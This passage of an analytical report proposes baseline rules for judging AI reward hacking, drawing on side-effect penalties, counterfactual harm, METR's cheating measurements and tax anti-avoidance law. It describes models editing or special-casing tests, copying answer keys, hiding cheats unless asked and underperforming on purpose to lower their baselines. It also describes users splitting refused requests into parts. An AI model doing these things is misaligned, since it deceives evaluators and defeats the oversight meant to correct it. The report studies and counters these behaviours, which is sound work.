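Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent by rewarding it for what it achieves. If the reward depends only on crossing a room quickly, the agent will walk through any vase in its path. Designers cannot list everything it should leave alone, so some of them subtract a general penalty for changing the environment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split this penalty into two choices: a baseline state, and a measure of how far the actual state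 deviates from it. At each step the agent receives:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, which depends on the state s and the action a. The baseline state is s′, and d is the actual state's deviation from it. The weight β sets how much disruption a given reward can justify, so with a sensible β an agent will break eggs to make an omelette but will not break a vase to finish a second sooner.

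The paper compares three baselines:

- starting state: the world as it was when the agent began
- inaction: the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began
- stepwise inaction: the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action, with all its earlier actions left in

Using the starting state as the baseline requires no prediction, but it penalises the agent for changes that other people cause. In one of the simulated environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once he eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is this kind of interference, agents using the starting-state baseline scored 0 with two of the three deviation measures. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

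Under the inaction baseline, the customer eats the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline fails in another environment, where a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will smash at the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and should then stop. But the vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. The agent does better by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

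As a simplified example of the incentive, suppose the episode lasts 20 steps, β is 2, and d is 1 whenever the vase is broken in one state and intact in the other. The vase breaks at step 5 if the agent does nothing, and at step 7 if the agent rescues it and puts it back.

| Baseline | Total reward for rescuing the vase and stopping | Total reward for rescuing it and putting it back |
|---|---|---|
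| Starting state (vase intact) | 50 | 50 − 28 = 22 |
| Inaction (vase broken from step 5) | 50 − 32 = 18 | 50 − 4 = 46 |
| Stepwise inaction | 50 − 2 = 48 | 50 − 4 = 46 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised once for rescuing the vase and again if it puts the vase back, so it has no reason to do so. This works only if d accounts for delayed effects. A vase that the agent has just put on the belt is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the next baseline. The researchers therefore compared what would happen later from each state if the agent did nothing more.

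In the experiments, five of the eight versions of the penalty led to offsetting under the inaction baseline, and none did under the stepwise one. The agent with no penalty scored 0.98 in the same environment, so those five versions did worse under the inaction baseline than having no penalty at all. These were tiny grid worlds, though, and the researchers gave the agent a perfect model of the results of inaction. An agent in a real office would have to predict those results, much as a court does.

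The stepwise baseline resembles the annihilation approach because it keeps the actual history and removes one act. Both can produce an absurd counterfactual. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would crash the car and spill the coffee in it, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. They suggest using "following the road" as the baseline instead, which in Part IVA terms replaces annihilation with reconstruction, but they say that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task.

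A baseline still leaves the size of the deviation open. An older measure registered only whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so breaking a hundred vases cost no more than breaking one. The paper's own measure, relative reachability, averages the loss over every possible state x:

d = average over all x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. Breaking more vases puts more states out of reach, so the penalty grows with the damage.

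### Side-effect penalties in 2026

Later work has changed the weight, the kind of agent and the use of the baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a method closely related to relative reachability that penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. It replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts during use, and offers formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Adjusting the weight during use addresses a practical weakness of the 2018 experiments, in which the researchers tuned the weight, β, for each environment by trying eight values and keeping the best.

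*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) applied a side-effect penalty to agents built on language models. The agents could do favours for one another, and some favours risked harming an absent team. Among favours designed as traps, the penalty cut the rate of harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount, so the penalty worked partly by making the agents less helpful. The researchers also tried feedback that used a counterfactual comparison to identify the exact code that had broken a test. They thought this could help agents keep granting favours but in safer ways.

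*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also uses the inaction baseline, in this case to judge a whole system. It defines "baseline value" as the expected value, by human preferences, of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Anything below that is detrimental. To distinguish minor harm, such as a broken vase, from a catastrophe, the paper adds a much lower reference point, "orthogonal value", the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. If baseline value is 100 and orthogonal value is 0, an agent that leaves the world at 60 has undone 40 per cent of the benefits that people had built up or otherwise enjoyed.

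This use of the no-agent baseline avoids the vase problem. Marklund and colleagues compare values, so a rescued vase is an improvement on the baseline, whereas under a measure of difference alone it is a deviation. Section 177C similarly counts only differences in the taxpayer's favour. But comparing values requires knowing what people value, and the side-effect penalty was an attempt to do without a full account of those values.

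### Harm and the choice of default

Harm raises the same issue in a form closer to law, because a person who complains of harm is comparing what happened with something else. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure it against a default action. For a given action and outcome:

harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

The expectation averages over what might have happened under the default, given everything known about what did happen. Taking the maximum with zero stops gains in some cases from cancelling losses in others.

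The main example in "Counterfactual Harm" (Richens et al., 2022) is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent recover in total. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. The recovery rates are the same, but half of the people whom treatment 2 kills would have survived without it. With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is therefore 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

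Changing the default changes these answers. The table applies the formula to cases that Richens and colleagues discuss, using the same survival rates:

| What happened | Default action | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor gave treatment 2 | No treatment | 0.1 |
| A doctor gave treatment 2, as the clinical guidelines required | Treatment 2 | 0 |
| A doctor gave nothing, although the guidelines required treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | 0.3 |
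| A passing bystander gave nothing | No treatment | 0 |

In the last two cases, the patient receives nothing and faces the same risk of death. The doctor's duty to treat is the only reason the doctor has done harm and the bystander has not. The default therefore depends on a judgement about what each person owed the patient, which the formula cannot provide. The researchers accept this and leave the choice of default to whoever uses the definition.

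Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default *utility* instead, meaning a level of welfare below which harm becomes possible. On their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome is worse for that person than the default utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They add a further condition for "strict" harm, that the alternative would not have led to something even worse.

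A diner who doesn't tip leaves the waiter worse off than if they had tipped. Beckers and colleagues would set the default at receiving a tip in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, so the diner has harmed the waiter. They would set it at receiving no tip in much of Europe, so the same conduct there does no harm, even though the waiter loses just as much.

A default utility has the advantage of not excusing people for following the usual procedure. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe reaction to the drug. If the default action is "follow the guidelines", the doctor counts as causing no harm, as in the second row of the table. Beckers and colleagues consider that plainly wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that the sensible default in such a case is no treatment. That gives the expected answer, but it shows how much depends on picking the default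 after hearing the facts.

The result also depends on which alternatives are considered. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. If the only alternative was to hit the stationary car, which would have hurt Bob more, the self-driving car harmed him but not strictly. Bob says it should have alerted him, because he could have swerved. The manufacturer had left that option out because it assumed that drivers need 10 seconds to react, and the crash was 8 seconds away. If Bob is right that he could have swerved, adding that option makes the injury a strict harm. But his claim is as hard to test as a taxpayer's account of a sale that never took place.

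The two groups also disagree about backup causes, which resemble the tax cases where one avoidance scheme would have replaced another. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. A simple comparison finds no harm, because he would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues find harm by holding fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Richens and colleagues object with a counterexample in which an officer leaves a drowning soldier in a river and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. A second sniper would have shot him if the officer had attempted a rescue. Holding the second sniper's inaction fixed makes the officer responsible for harm that he could not have prevented. Neither paper gives a general rule for deciding which facts to hold fixed.

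### Three estimates of one model's ability

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had to choose a baseline for cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR 2026). It was estimating the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defined cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

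Each way of treating those attempts implies an assumption about what the model would have achieved honestly. Let q be the chance that an attempt would have succeeded if the model had not cheated. Then:

honest success rate = (honest successes + q × cheating attempts) ÷ all attempts

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in four and cheats in four. The table sets this invented example beside METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol:

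| Treatment of cheating | Assumption about q | Success rate in the example | METR's time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 0: the model would have failed | 20% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | Same as in the honest attempts, here 1/3 | 33% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | 1: the model would have succeeded | 60% | Over 270 hours | None given |

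METR did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement, and the highest is well beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which helps explain the very wide interval. Discarding them also assumes that cheating is unrelated to how the honest work was going.

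METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This can be defended as a disqualification, which requires no prediction of how the model would have done without cheating, just as an athlete who takes a short cut gets no time, however fast he might have run. But METR wanted to know what the model could do, and a disqualification is a poor measure of ability. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this method puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Counting cheating as failure gives the lowest estimate of the model's ability, which is the least cautious estimate to rely on when the concern is a dangerous capability.

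METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which led it to believe that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This was reasonable, though the scores came from the company whose model was being tested. The measurement problem apparently remains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described AI R&D-relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure in a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

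### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

If an honest attempt could never succeed, q is zero and there is no dispute about its value. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built the coding tasks in *ImpossibleBench* on this principle. They altered the automatic tests in two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (self-contained programming problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software), so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. In a "one-off" task, one expected answer is wrong, such as 3 where the correct count is 2. In a "conflicting" task, an added test contradicts an existing one.

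The researchers instructed models to follow the written specification, to stop and report flawed tests, and not to edit them. A program that follows the specification fails the altered tests, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. Each version of the benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench. A language model wrote the alterations, and for SWE-bench the researchers checked that both the original correct repair and an empty repair failed the altered tests.

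OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a particular test or gave a different answer the second time a test called it. In one case GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

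Cheating rates depended heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time with a loose prompt and 1 per cent with the strictest. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting it stop and ask for human help reduced its rate from 54 to 9 per cent, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also reduced honest performance on the original tasks. So even with a fixed baseline, a model's cheating rate under one set of instructions may be quite different under another.

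The baseline also depends on the quality of the altered tests. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, left out 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the alteration had broken the test file, for example by stopping it from compiling. The original quality check could easily miss this fault, since a broken test file fails every code fix, correct or not. An honest pass is still impossible on such a task, but a model that repairs the test file may be trying to help, and the benchmark would count a resulting pass as cheating.

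Impossible tasks show how readily a model cheats when honest work cannot succeed, but not the value of q for an ordinary task, which METR needed. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found cheating rates from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt that stressed valid methods reduced the average by only about 6 percentage points. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten categories of work including mathematics and professional tasks, also found that leading models still cheat often.

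There is some evidence on whether models cheat because they are stuck. *Breaking Bad* (2026) tracked an internal signal associated with a task going badly. In 85 per cent of cheating transcripts, the signal was higher just before the cheating than ten to twenty turns earlier. That would suggest a low q, and so favour counting cheating as failure. But the signal reached the same level at some point in 73 per cent of the transcripts without cheating. Zhong and colleagues also found that models cheated more on the impossible version of a task when the original was easy, perhaps because cheating too takes some understanding of the code. Neither result justifies assigning one value of q to every attempt.

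Some tests check whether a model stayed within set limits, so they need no baseline estimate of what it could have achieved honestly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes giving models difficult or impossible tasks and recording whether they went beyond the target they had permission to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures for its new product. A test of this kind would also miss a model that cheats without leaving its permitted target.

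## Writing a baseline into a purpose-based rule for AI

A developer can ban each known exploit by name, but a trained model may then find another. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested this with 72 simulated sets of regulations. They based 32 of these on real rules with known loopholes, and removed the amendments that had closed them. They then trained a language model by rewarding it for high scores under the rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. The model rediscovered the loopholes behind 61 per cent of those amendments. The researchers patched each loophole the model found, but it then found subtler ones. This supports a catch-all rule only indirectly, because the study did not test one, and a second language model simulated the results of each strategy.

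Other writers have connected exploits with tax avoidance and with law more generally. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares reward hacking, the usual research term for exploits, to legal tax avoidance by corporations. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) argues that law can also guide AI systems, because ideas such as authority, good faith and loyalty already address similar problems between people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and lists methods of legal interpretation as one of its three branches.

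The essay *can we rely on law*, on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to proposing an anti-avoidance rule. It recommends catch-all lists and purpose-based definitions, and mentions general anti-avoidance rules in a note. But it is about laws for AI developers, not the conduct of a model, and it sets no baseline.

### The draft clause

The clause below is original to this report, and no legislature or developer has adopted it. It adapts section 177CB, as published by AustLII, and the court decisions on Part IVA. "Reviewer" means whoever applies the rule, such as an evaluator or a regulator.

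1. This rule applies if the record shows that an AI system or a user took steps for the dominant purpose of obtaining a score, a pass or a restricted result without meeting the requirement behind it. It applies even if the steps gained nothing.
2. The challenged steps are those that served that purpose. They exclude work that an honest attempt would also have needed.
3. If a complete attempt remains after the reviewer removes the challenged steps, the baseline is the result that the original check gives it.
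4. If not, the baseline is the result of an honest attempt at the same task with the same tools and limits, or of the same request made openly.
5. The reviewer must not reject an honest attempt because it would have lost score or access.
6. An attempt that would itself fall under paragraph 1 cannot be the baseline.
7. If honest attempts give different results, the baseline is their average. A test for a dangerous ability uses the highest result instead.
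8. The reviewer must prove the purpose. Whoever controls the model must supply evidence for the baseline, from runs planned in advance. Without that evidence, the reviewer may use the least favourable baseline that the record supports.
9. The reviewer must reject the result and replace any score with the baseline. In training or enforcement, the reviewer must also deduct enough to stop exploits from paying.

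### Purpose first, gain second

Part IVA applies only if there was a tax benefit. A similar condition would be a mistake in a rule for AI, because unauthorised conduct can be wrong even if it gains nothing. Suppose an agent looking for an answer key opens a folder it has no permission to open and finds it empty. It then does the task honestly and scores no higher than it would have otherwise, but nobody would want it to keep opening such folders. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes a legal principle that people who act for others must stay within their authority, and that principle does not depend on whether they gain anything.

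Paragraph 1 of the clause therefore classifies conduct by its purpose, and the baseline in paragraphs 3 to 7 measures what the conduct gained. The rule covers the agent with the empty folder even though its measured gain is zero.

Keeping the two apart also prevents the opposite mistake of treating every unexplained gain as an exploit. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking, notes that a program may pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones because it has a bug the visible tests missed, not because it cheated. The study counts exploits only among programs that pass the visible tests, since a program that fails them has exploited nothing. That suits a study of how models earn rewards, but a safety rule also needs to cover failed attempts.

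Applying paragraph 1 means identifying what the requirement was for, which resembles New Zealand's test of what Parliament contemplated. The drawback is that someone must say what a vague task was meant to require. Vagueness does not always excuse a model, though. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) found that models selectively misread ambiguous requests when their other instructions conflicted with what the user wanted. According to the paper, exploiting a loophole requires working out the other party's goal.

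Like an Australian court, the reviewer judges purpose from the record to avoid inquiring into a state of mind. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) states that reward hacking requires neither deception nor an intent to evade evaluation, so a rule that depended on proof of intent could miss much of it.

There is some evidence that a record is enough. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave three Claude models coding tasks from ImpossibleBench, whose altered tests no honest program can pass, and logged every action in a record they could not change. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did most of the cheating and also acted as judge. It identified all 55 cheating passes and flagged 5 of 202 honest ones. Fixed rules, such as a search for expected answers copied into the code, caught only 27 of the 55. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) also found that a model was a very good judge in unambiguous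 cases. The cheating in *Truthgate*'s main study was all fairly plain, so the results don't show how well a judge would handle an exploit with a plausible excuse.

### A coding agent that edits its tests

Suppose a coding agent has an hour to repair a program, and each of ten tests is worth 10 points. After six minutes, its code passes two tests. The agent then rewrites the other eight tests so that they pass, and scores 100. The scores and success rates in this case and the next two are invented.

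The challenged steps are the edits to the tests. They don't include reading the tests, because an honest programmer would do that too. The boundary of the exploit matters as much as the boundary of a tax scheme. If the reviewer treated the whole session as the exploit, removing it would leave no code and a score of 0. Paragraph 2 avoids this by keeping steps that have an honest use, although an agent could sometimes present part of an exploit as ordinary preparation.

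The reviewer removes the edits by restoring the original tests, then reruns the agent's code, which scores 20. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) does something similar on a larger scale by scoring the same programs with a leaky evaluator and a strict one. The gap between the two pass rates shows how much the leak raised the scores, and nobody has to predict what the model would otherwise have written.

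Deletion is enough if the agent finished its work and then interfered with the marking. This agent stopped working with 54 minutes left. A score of 20 is fair for the code it wrote, but is weak evidence of what it would have achieved if it had kept working. Early cheating may be common, since in 16 of Ghosh's 55 cases the agent put the cheat into its first version of the code, before running any tests.

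Under paragraph 4, the reviewer therefore reruns the task ten times with the same model version, instructions and time limit, but locks the test files. The agent scores 50, 60, 70, 70, 80, 80, 80, 90, 100 and 100.

| Baseline | Score | Gain from the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the edits | 20 | 80 |
| Lowest honest run | 50 | 50 |
| Average honest run | 78 | 22 |
| Most common honest score | 80 | 20 |
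| Highest honest run | 100 | 0 |

Paragraph 7 uses the average because it is the best estimate of what one more honest attempt would have scored. The highest and lowest scores depend too much on the number of reruns, since each extra run can only raise the highest or lower the lowest. A developer who kept going would eventually find a run that made the gain disappear. The most common score is unstable in a small sample, and here one more 70 would produce a tie. An Australian court cannot take such an average because it has no record of how often the same owner would have chosen each kind of sale.

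Ten runs give only a rough average. These scores have a standard deviation of about 16, so the 95 per cent interval is about 66 to 90 for the average and about 10 to 34 for the gain. Four times as many runs would roughly halve the width of both intervals. For a task that the agent can only pass or fail, the average is a pass rate, which estimates q, the chance of honest success that METR had to assume when it decided how to treat GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

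The average also gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. That makes sense for estimating ability, but a user who needed a working program still has one that passes two tests out of ten. Paragraph 9 therefore rejects the program itself, whatever score the reviewer substitutes.

### Getting honest reruns

If the reviewer leaves the test files unlocked, the agent may cheat again in some reruns. Preventing the exploit is better than discarding those reruns, because the agent may cheat on the runs that were going badly. Discarding METR's cheating attempts has the same weakness.

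Changing the instructions can also make honest runs more likely. In Ghosh's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of the same 60 impossible tasks with the ordinary prompt. A sentence saying that an AI reviewer would read the transcript reduced this to 8, "This session is recorded" reduced it to 6, and an instruction not to write special cases for the tests reduced it to 1. With the sentence about the AI reviewer, the model still passed 29 of the 30 original, possible tasks, the same as before. So a reviewer may be able to get honest runs without making the model worse at the work, though tasks this easy would not reveal a moderate change in ability.

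Other exploits remain possible even if the test file is locked. The agent might say that if it could not have edited the tests, it would have written code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. That code would also score 100, so the gain from editing the tests, measured against this baseline, would be zero. Paragraph 6 excludes this baseline, as the judge in *Hilton* excluded a second avoidance scheme.

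The exclusion avoids the circularity that arose in *Hilton*, because paragraph 1 classifies an attempt without measuring a gain. The reviewer only has to inspect each rerun for an exploit. But an exploit could go unnoticed and raise the baseline. None of the agents in Ghosh's main study left an edited test behind, but all 55 cheating passes contained code written to fit a particular test. The reviewer should therefore score the reruns with tests that the agent has never seen.

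### An agent that says it would have given up

In the second case, an agent finds an answer key, copies it and scores 100. It later says that it would otherwise have given up and scored 0. RCI made a similar argument about its share transfer, which reduced the company's tax benefit to nothing. For a test score, the argument instead raises the gain to 100. But it also lowers the estimate of the agent's ability to 0, which would suit a developer whose model was close to a safety limit.

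Under paragraph 5, the reviewer ignores that honest work would have scored lower than using the answer key. Otherwise, the exploit's advantage would become the reason for assuming that the agent would not have attempted the work honestly. Part IVA ignores income tax for the same reason. The agent's statement, like a taxpayer's testimony, carries little weight by itself.

Suppose the reviewer removes the answer key and runs the task ten times. In four runs, the agent stops immediately. In the other six, it works until the time limit and averages 50. The reviewer then repeats all ten runs with an instruction to keep working, and the average is 40.

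| Treatment of the four runs that stopped | Baseline | Gain from the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Count each as 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Leave them out | 50 | 50 |
| Repeat all ten with an instruction to keep working | 40 | 60 |

The last line is the best baseline, because it doesn't treat stopping as inability or assume that the agent stopped at random. Its drawback is that it replaces the agent's ordinary behaviour with behaviour the reviewer asked for. A developer could fairly object that the figure of 40 overstates the practical capability of an agent that stops at once in four runs out of ten.

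If no correct program can pass the tests, the agent should give up and report the problem, and that report is the baseline. Paragraph 5 excludes the lost score as a reason for stopping, but the agent can still stop because the task is impossible. In an early trial by Ghosh, a small model had to repair programs whose tests contradicted each other. When the prompt forbade editing the tests and told the model to say if the tests could not all pass, it reported failure in all 12 runs. Without the second instruction, it claimed to have finished in 4 of 12 runs, though it disclosed the failing tests each time.

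The record may also contradict an agent's claim that it had run out of honest options. Ghosh found that a streak of failed tests beforehand distinguished cheating runs from the others no better than chance. The model typically cheated on its fourth turn. This seems to conflict with the signal of trouble that *Breaking Bad* found before cheating, but agents on impossible tasks can see the contradiction in the tests before they try anything.

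### A refused request in parts

In the third case, a model refuses to give a user a restricted result, so the user divides the request into five harmless-looking parts, sends them separately and assembles the answers. Any fixed boundary encourages this kind of arrangement. According to *can we rely on law*, when American export controls covered companies at least 50 per cent owned by a listed company, exporters used companies that were 49.9 per cent owned.

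Deletion would be too harsh. Removing all five questions leaves the user with nothing, but the same is true of anyone who works through a long project one question at a time. The reviewer instead compares what the user obtained with the same request made openly. This depends on how the reviewer describes the request:

| What the reviewer treats as the open request | Chance that the model grants it | Gain in access |
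|---|---|---|
| Each part as the user sent it | 100% | 0 |
| The assembled result | 4% | 96 percentage points |
| General help with the subject | 90% | 10 percentage points |

The first description includes the division into parts, so it can never reveal an evasion. The third leaves out what made the result restricted. The second preserves what the user ended up with, as section 177CB does with the results of a scheme. The 4 per cent comes from sending the open request 50 times to the version of the model the user had, which grants it twice.

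The user may say that they would never have made the open request because the model would have refused it. Under paragraph 5, the reviewer cannot treat this as a reason to choose another baseline. Otherwise, people who avoided the restriction could use the restriction itself as a defence, and the defence would be stronger the more certain the refusal was.

A large gain in access does not prove an evasion, because models sometimes refuse reasonable requests. The reviewer still has to find the purpose under paragraph 1. Evidence of that purpose would include an earlier refusal of the whole request, parts sent from different accounts, and parts that are useful only together. The user might answer that each part served a separate job. The open request should also include any true explanation the user could have given, such as a professional reason for needing the result. The reviewer often cannot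 check such an explanation, so this allowance also protects some dishonest users.

### Who must show what

In a tax appeal, the taxpayer bears the burden of proof on every issue. Paragraph 8 divides that burden and requires the reviewer to prove the purpose, because a finding of cheating is an accusation and the log is the best evidence for it. The reviewer should also ask the agent for a report. In Ghosh's study, the models disclosed the special case in every cheating run when asked, but Sonnet and Opus never mentioned it unasked in 52 cheating runs.

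Whoever controls the model must supply the evidence for the baseline because they have the facts, which is also why a taxpayer must supply it. They can also run the event again, which no taxpayer can do. In the third case, it would be unfair to put this burden on the user, who cannot send 50 test requests to last month's version of a model. The provider can, so it bears the burden even though it is the one complaining.

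Paragraph 8 requires the developer to plan the runs in advance, fixing the model version, the prompt, the number of attempts and the method of scoring, because a developer could otherwise run many batches and submit the best one. Ghosh did this with software that would not start a paid run if the prompt or the rules differed from the registered version. If a developer supplies nothing, the reviewer can use the least favourable baseline. For the agent that edited its tests, that baseline is the 20 from deletion. In a test for a dangerous ability, it may be the assumption that the model would have succeeded honestly.

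Meeting this burden costs money. All of Ghosh's experiments cost $317.75 in model fees, but the tasks were short. Repeating a task that takes an agent several days would cost far more, so a small research group might have to accept a poor baseline.

### What follows from a finding

Replacing the score with the baseline is not enough to discourage exploits. An agent that loses only its gain when caught, and keeps it otherwise, does better on average by cheating. Let s be the score from the exploit, b the baseline, p the share of exploits that the reviewer detects and d the deduction below the baseline. Cheating earns p(b − d) + (1 − p)s on average, while an honest attempt earns b. For cheating not to pay:

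d > (1 − p)(s − b) ÷ p

The table gives the smallest deduction that meets this condition when the exploit scores 100. The second detection rate is that of Ghosh's fixed rules.

| Exploits detected | Deduction if the baseline is 78 | Deduction if the baseline is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4 | 11 |
| 49% | 23 | 104 |

Better detection is much more useful than a larger penalty, which also does more damage when the reviewer is wrong. *hacktrace* (2026) trained coding models with penalties based on detectors. In one setting, penalties based on a self-report detector reduced the reward for honest passing attempts by an average of 0.6 units.

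The same study shows why the deduction should start from the baseline rather than from the score the exploit earned. On tasks that no honest program could pass, its penalties still left a cheating pass with a reward of 0.56 or 0.66, depending on the detector. A failed attempt received about −0.08, so cheating remained the best option. Under paragraph 9, a detected cheat would receive the reward for an honest failure, minus a further penalty.

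A deduction may work badly if the agent's instructions mention it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as purchasing agents under an environmental rule, when suppliers that met the rule cost nearly twice as much. They found that stating a penalty can turn an obligation into a cost that the agent weighs against the savings. The effect varied, and compliance rates differed between models by up to 46 percentage points under identical conditions. It would be sensible to state the duty plainly in the instructions and leave the deduction to the scoring, although a model may still learn the size of the deduction over many rounds of training.

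### A model that lowers its own baseline

The baseline comes from the model's own honest runs, so a model can lower it by doing worse in them. Suppose the agent that edited its tests could average 78 on the reruns but averages 30. The measured gain rises from 22 to 70, and the estimate of the agent's ability falls from 78 to 30. If evaluators restrict models above a certain level of ability, the agent could avoid the restrictions by doing worse.

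Training can encourage this without any planning by the model. Some developers might reward a model for improving on its baseline:

reward = score − baseline

If the baseline score is subtracted from the model's reward, every point the model loses in its baseline runs adds a point to that reward. The simplest protection is to keep the baseline runs out of the reward and to fix the baseline before training on the task begins.

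Reruns should also look like ordinary work. In Ghosh's baseline runs, only 1 of 570 transcripts contained a remark that the task looked like a test or benchmark, but the record did not include the models' private reasoning, which may have contained more such remarks. A reviewer can also compare the reruns with earlier versions of the model and with similar tasks. A sharp fall only on tasks where reviewers have found exploits would be suspicious.

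For dangerous abilities, paragraph 7 uses the highest run because a model then has to perform badly every time to hide what it can do. If it shows its real ability in one run out of ten, ten reruns have a 35 per cent chance of all missing it, but thirty have only a 4 per cent chance. The highest run may be a lucky one that overstates the model's usual ability, but that error is acceptable when the alternative is missing a danger.

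A provider can manipulate a baseline too. If it makes its model refuse more requests, an open request becomes less likely to succeed, and ordinary work done in stages starts to look like evasion. The reviewer should therefore use the version of the model that was running when the user sent the parts, and should ask whether the restriction was reasonable.

### Where the analogy fails

Reruns give a reviewer better evidence than any tax court has, but only about one version of a model under one prompt. In Ghosh's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated 43 per cent of the time on tasks with one altered answer, while Opus 5.5 cheated 5.6 per cent of the time, so one model is a poor guide to another from the same company. Many real tasks cannot be repeated. An agent that negotiated with a supplier last week cannot have the same conversation again, so a reviewer would have to simulate the supplier or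 predict the result, much as a court would.

Tax law also has an independent judge, whereas an AI developer may write the rule, run the model, hold the log and profit from a favourable finding. Kolt and colleagues observe that most alignment methods train AI systems to follow company policies or individual users' preferences, with little public input. Paragraph 8 limits what a developer can do with the evidence, but it cannot make the developer impartial. If the finding affects whether a model can be released, the reviewer should come from outside the company.

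The largest difference is that Part IVA can work after the event, because the Commissioner can usually recover the tax with an amended assessment. If an AI agent has deleted a database or a user has obtained a dangerous result, lowering a score does not undo the damage. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that an approach based on sanctions will surely fail against AI systems that find legal tricks beyond human understanding, since nobody would know there was anything to punish. A rule for AI therefore has to guide conduct beforehand, but a general anti-avoidance rule does this poorly.

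Part of the vagueness in such rules is deliberate. *Tax Uncertainty* (Pagone, 2009) lists preventing avoidance among the reasons drafters leave tax statutes uncertain. The uncertainty deters people from testing the limits, but it has led scholars such as Prebble and Prebble, in *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance Breach ...*, to examine whether these rules are compatible with the rule of law. *can we rely on law* argues that broad standards work best for unusual conduct that a court can consider case by case, whereas many AI systems could produce plausible workarounds at the same time.

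An agent in the middle of a task cannot run ten honest attempts to find its baseline, so it needs a simpler question, such as whether a step would have any point if nobody were checking the work. Repairing the program would still have a point, but editing a failing test would not. The question would wrongly rule out a few harmless steps, such as putting an answer in the format that the marking software requires, so the instructions would have to allow whatever the task expressly asks for.

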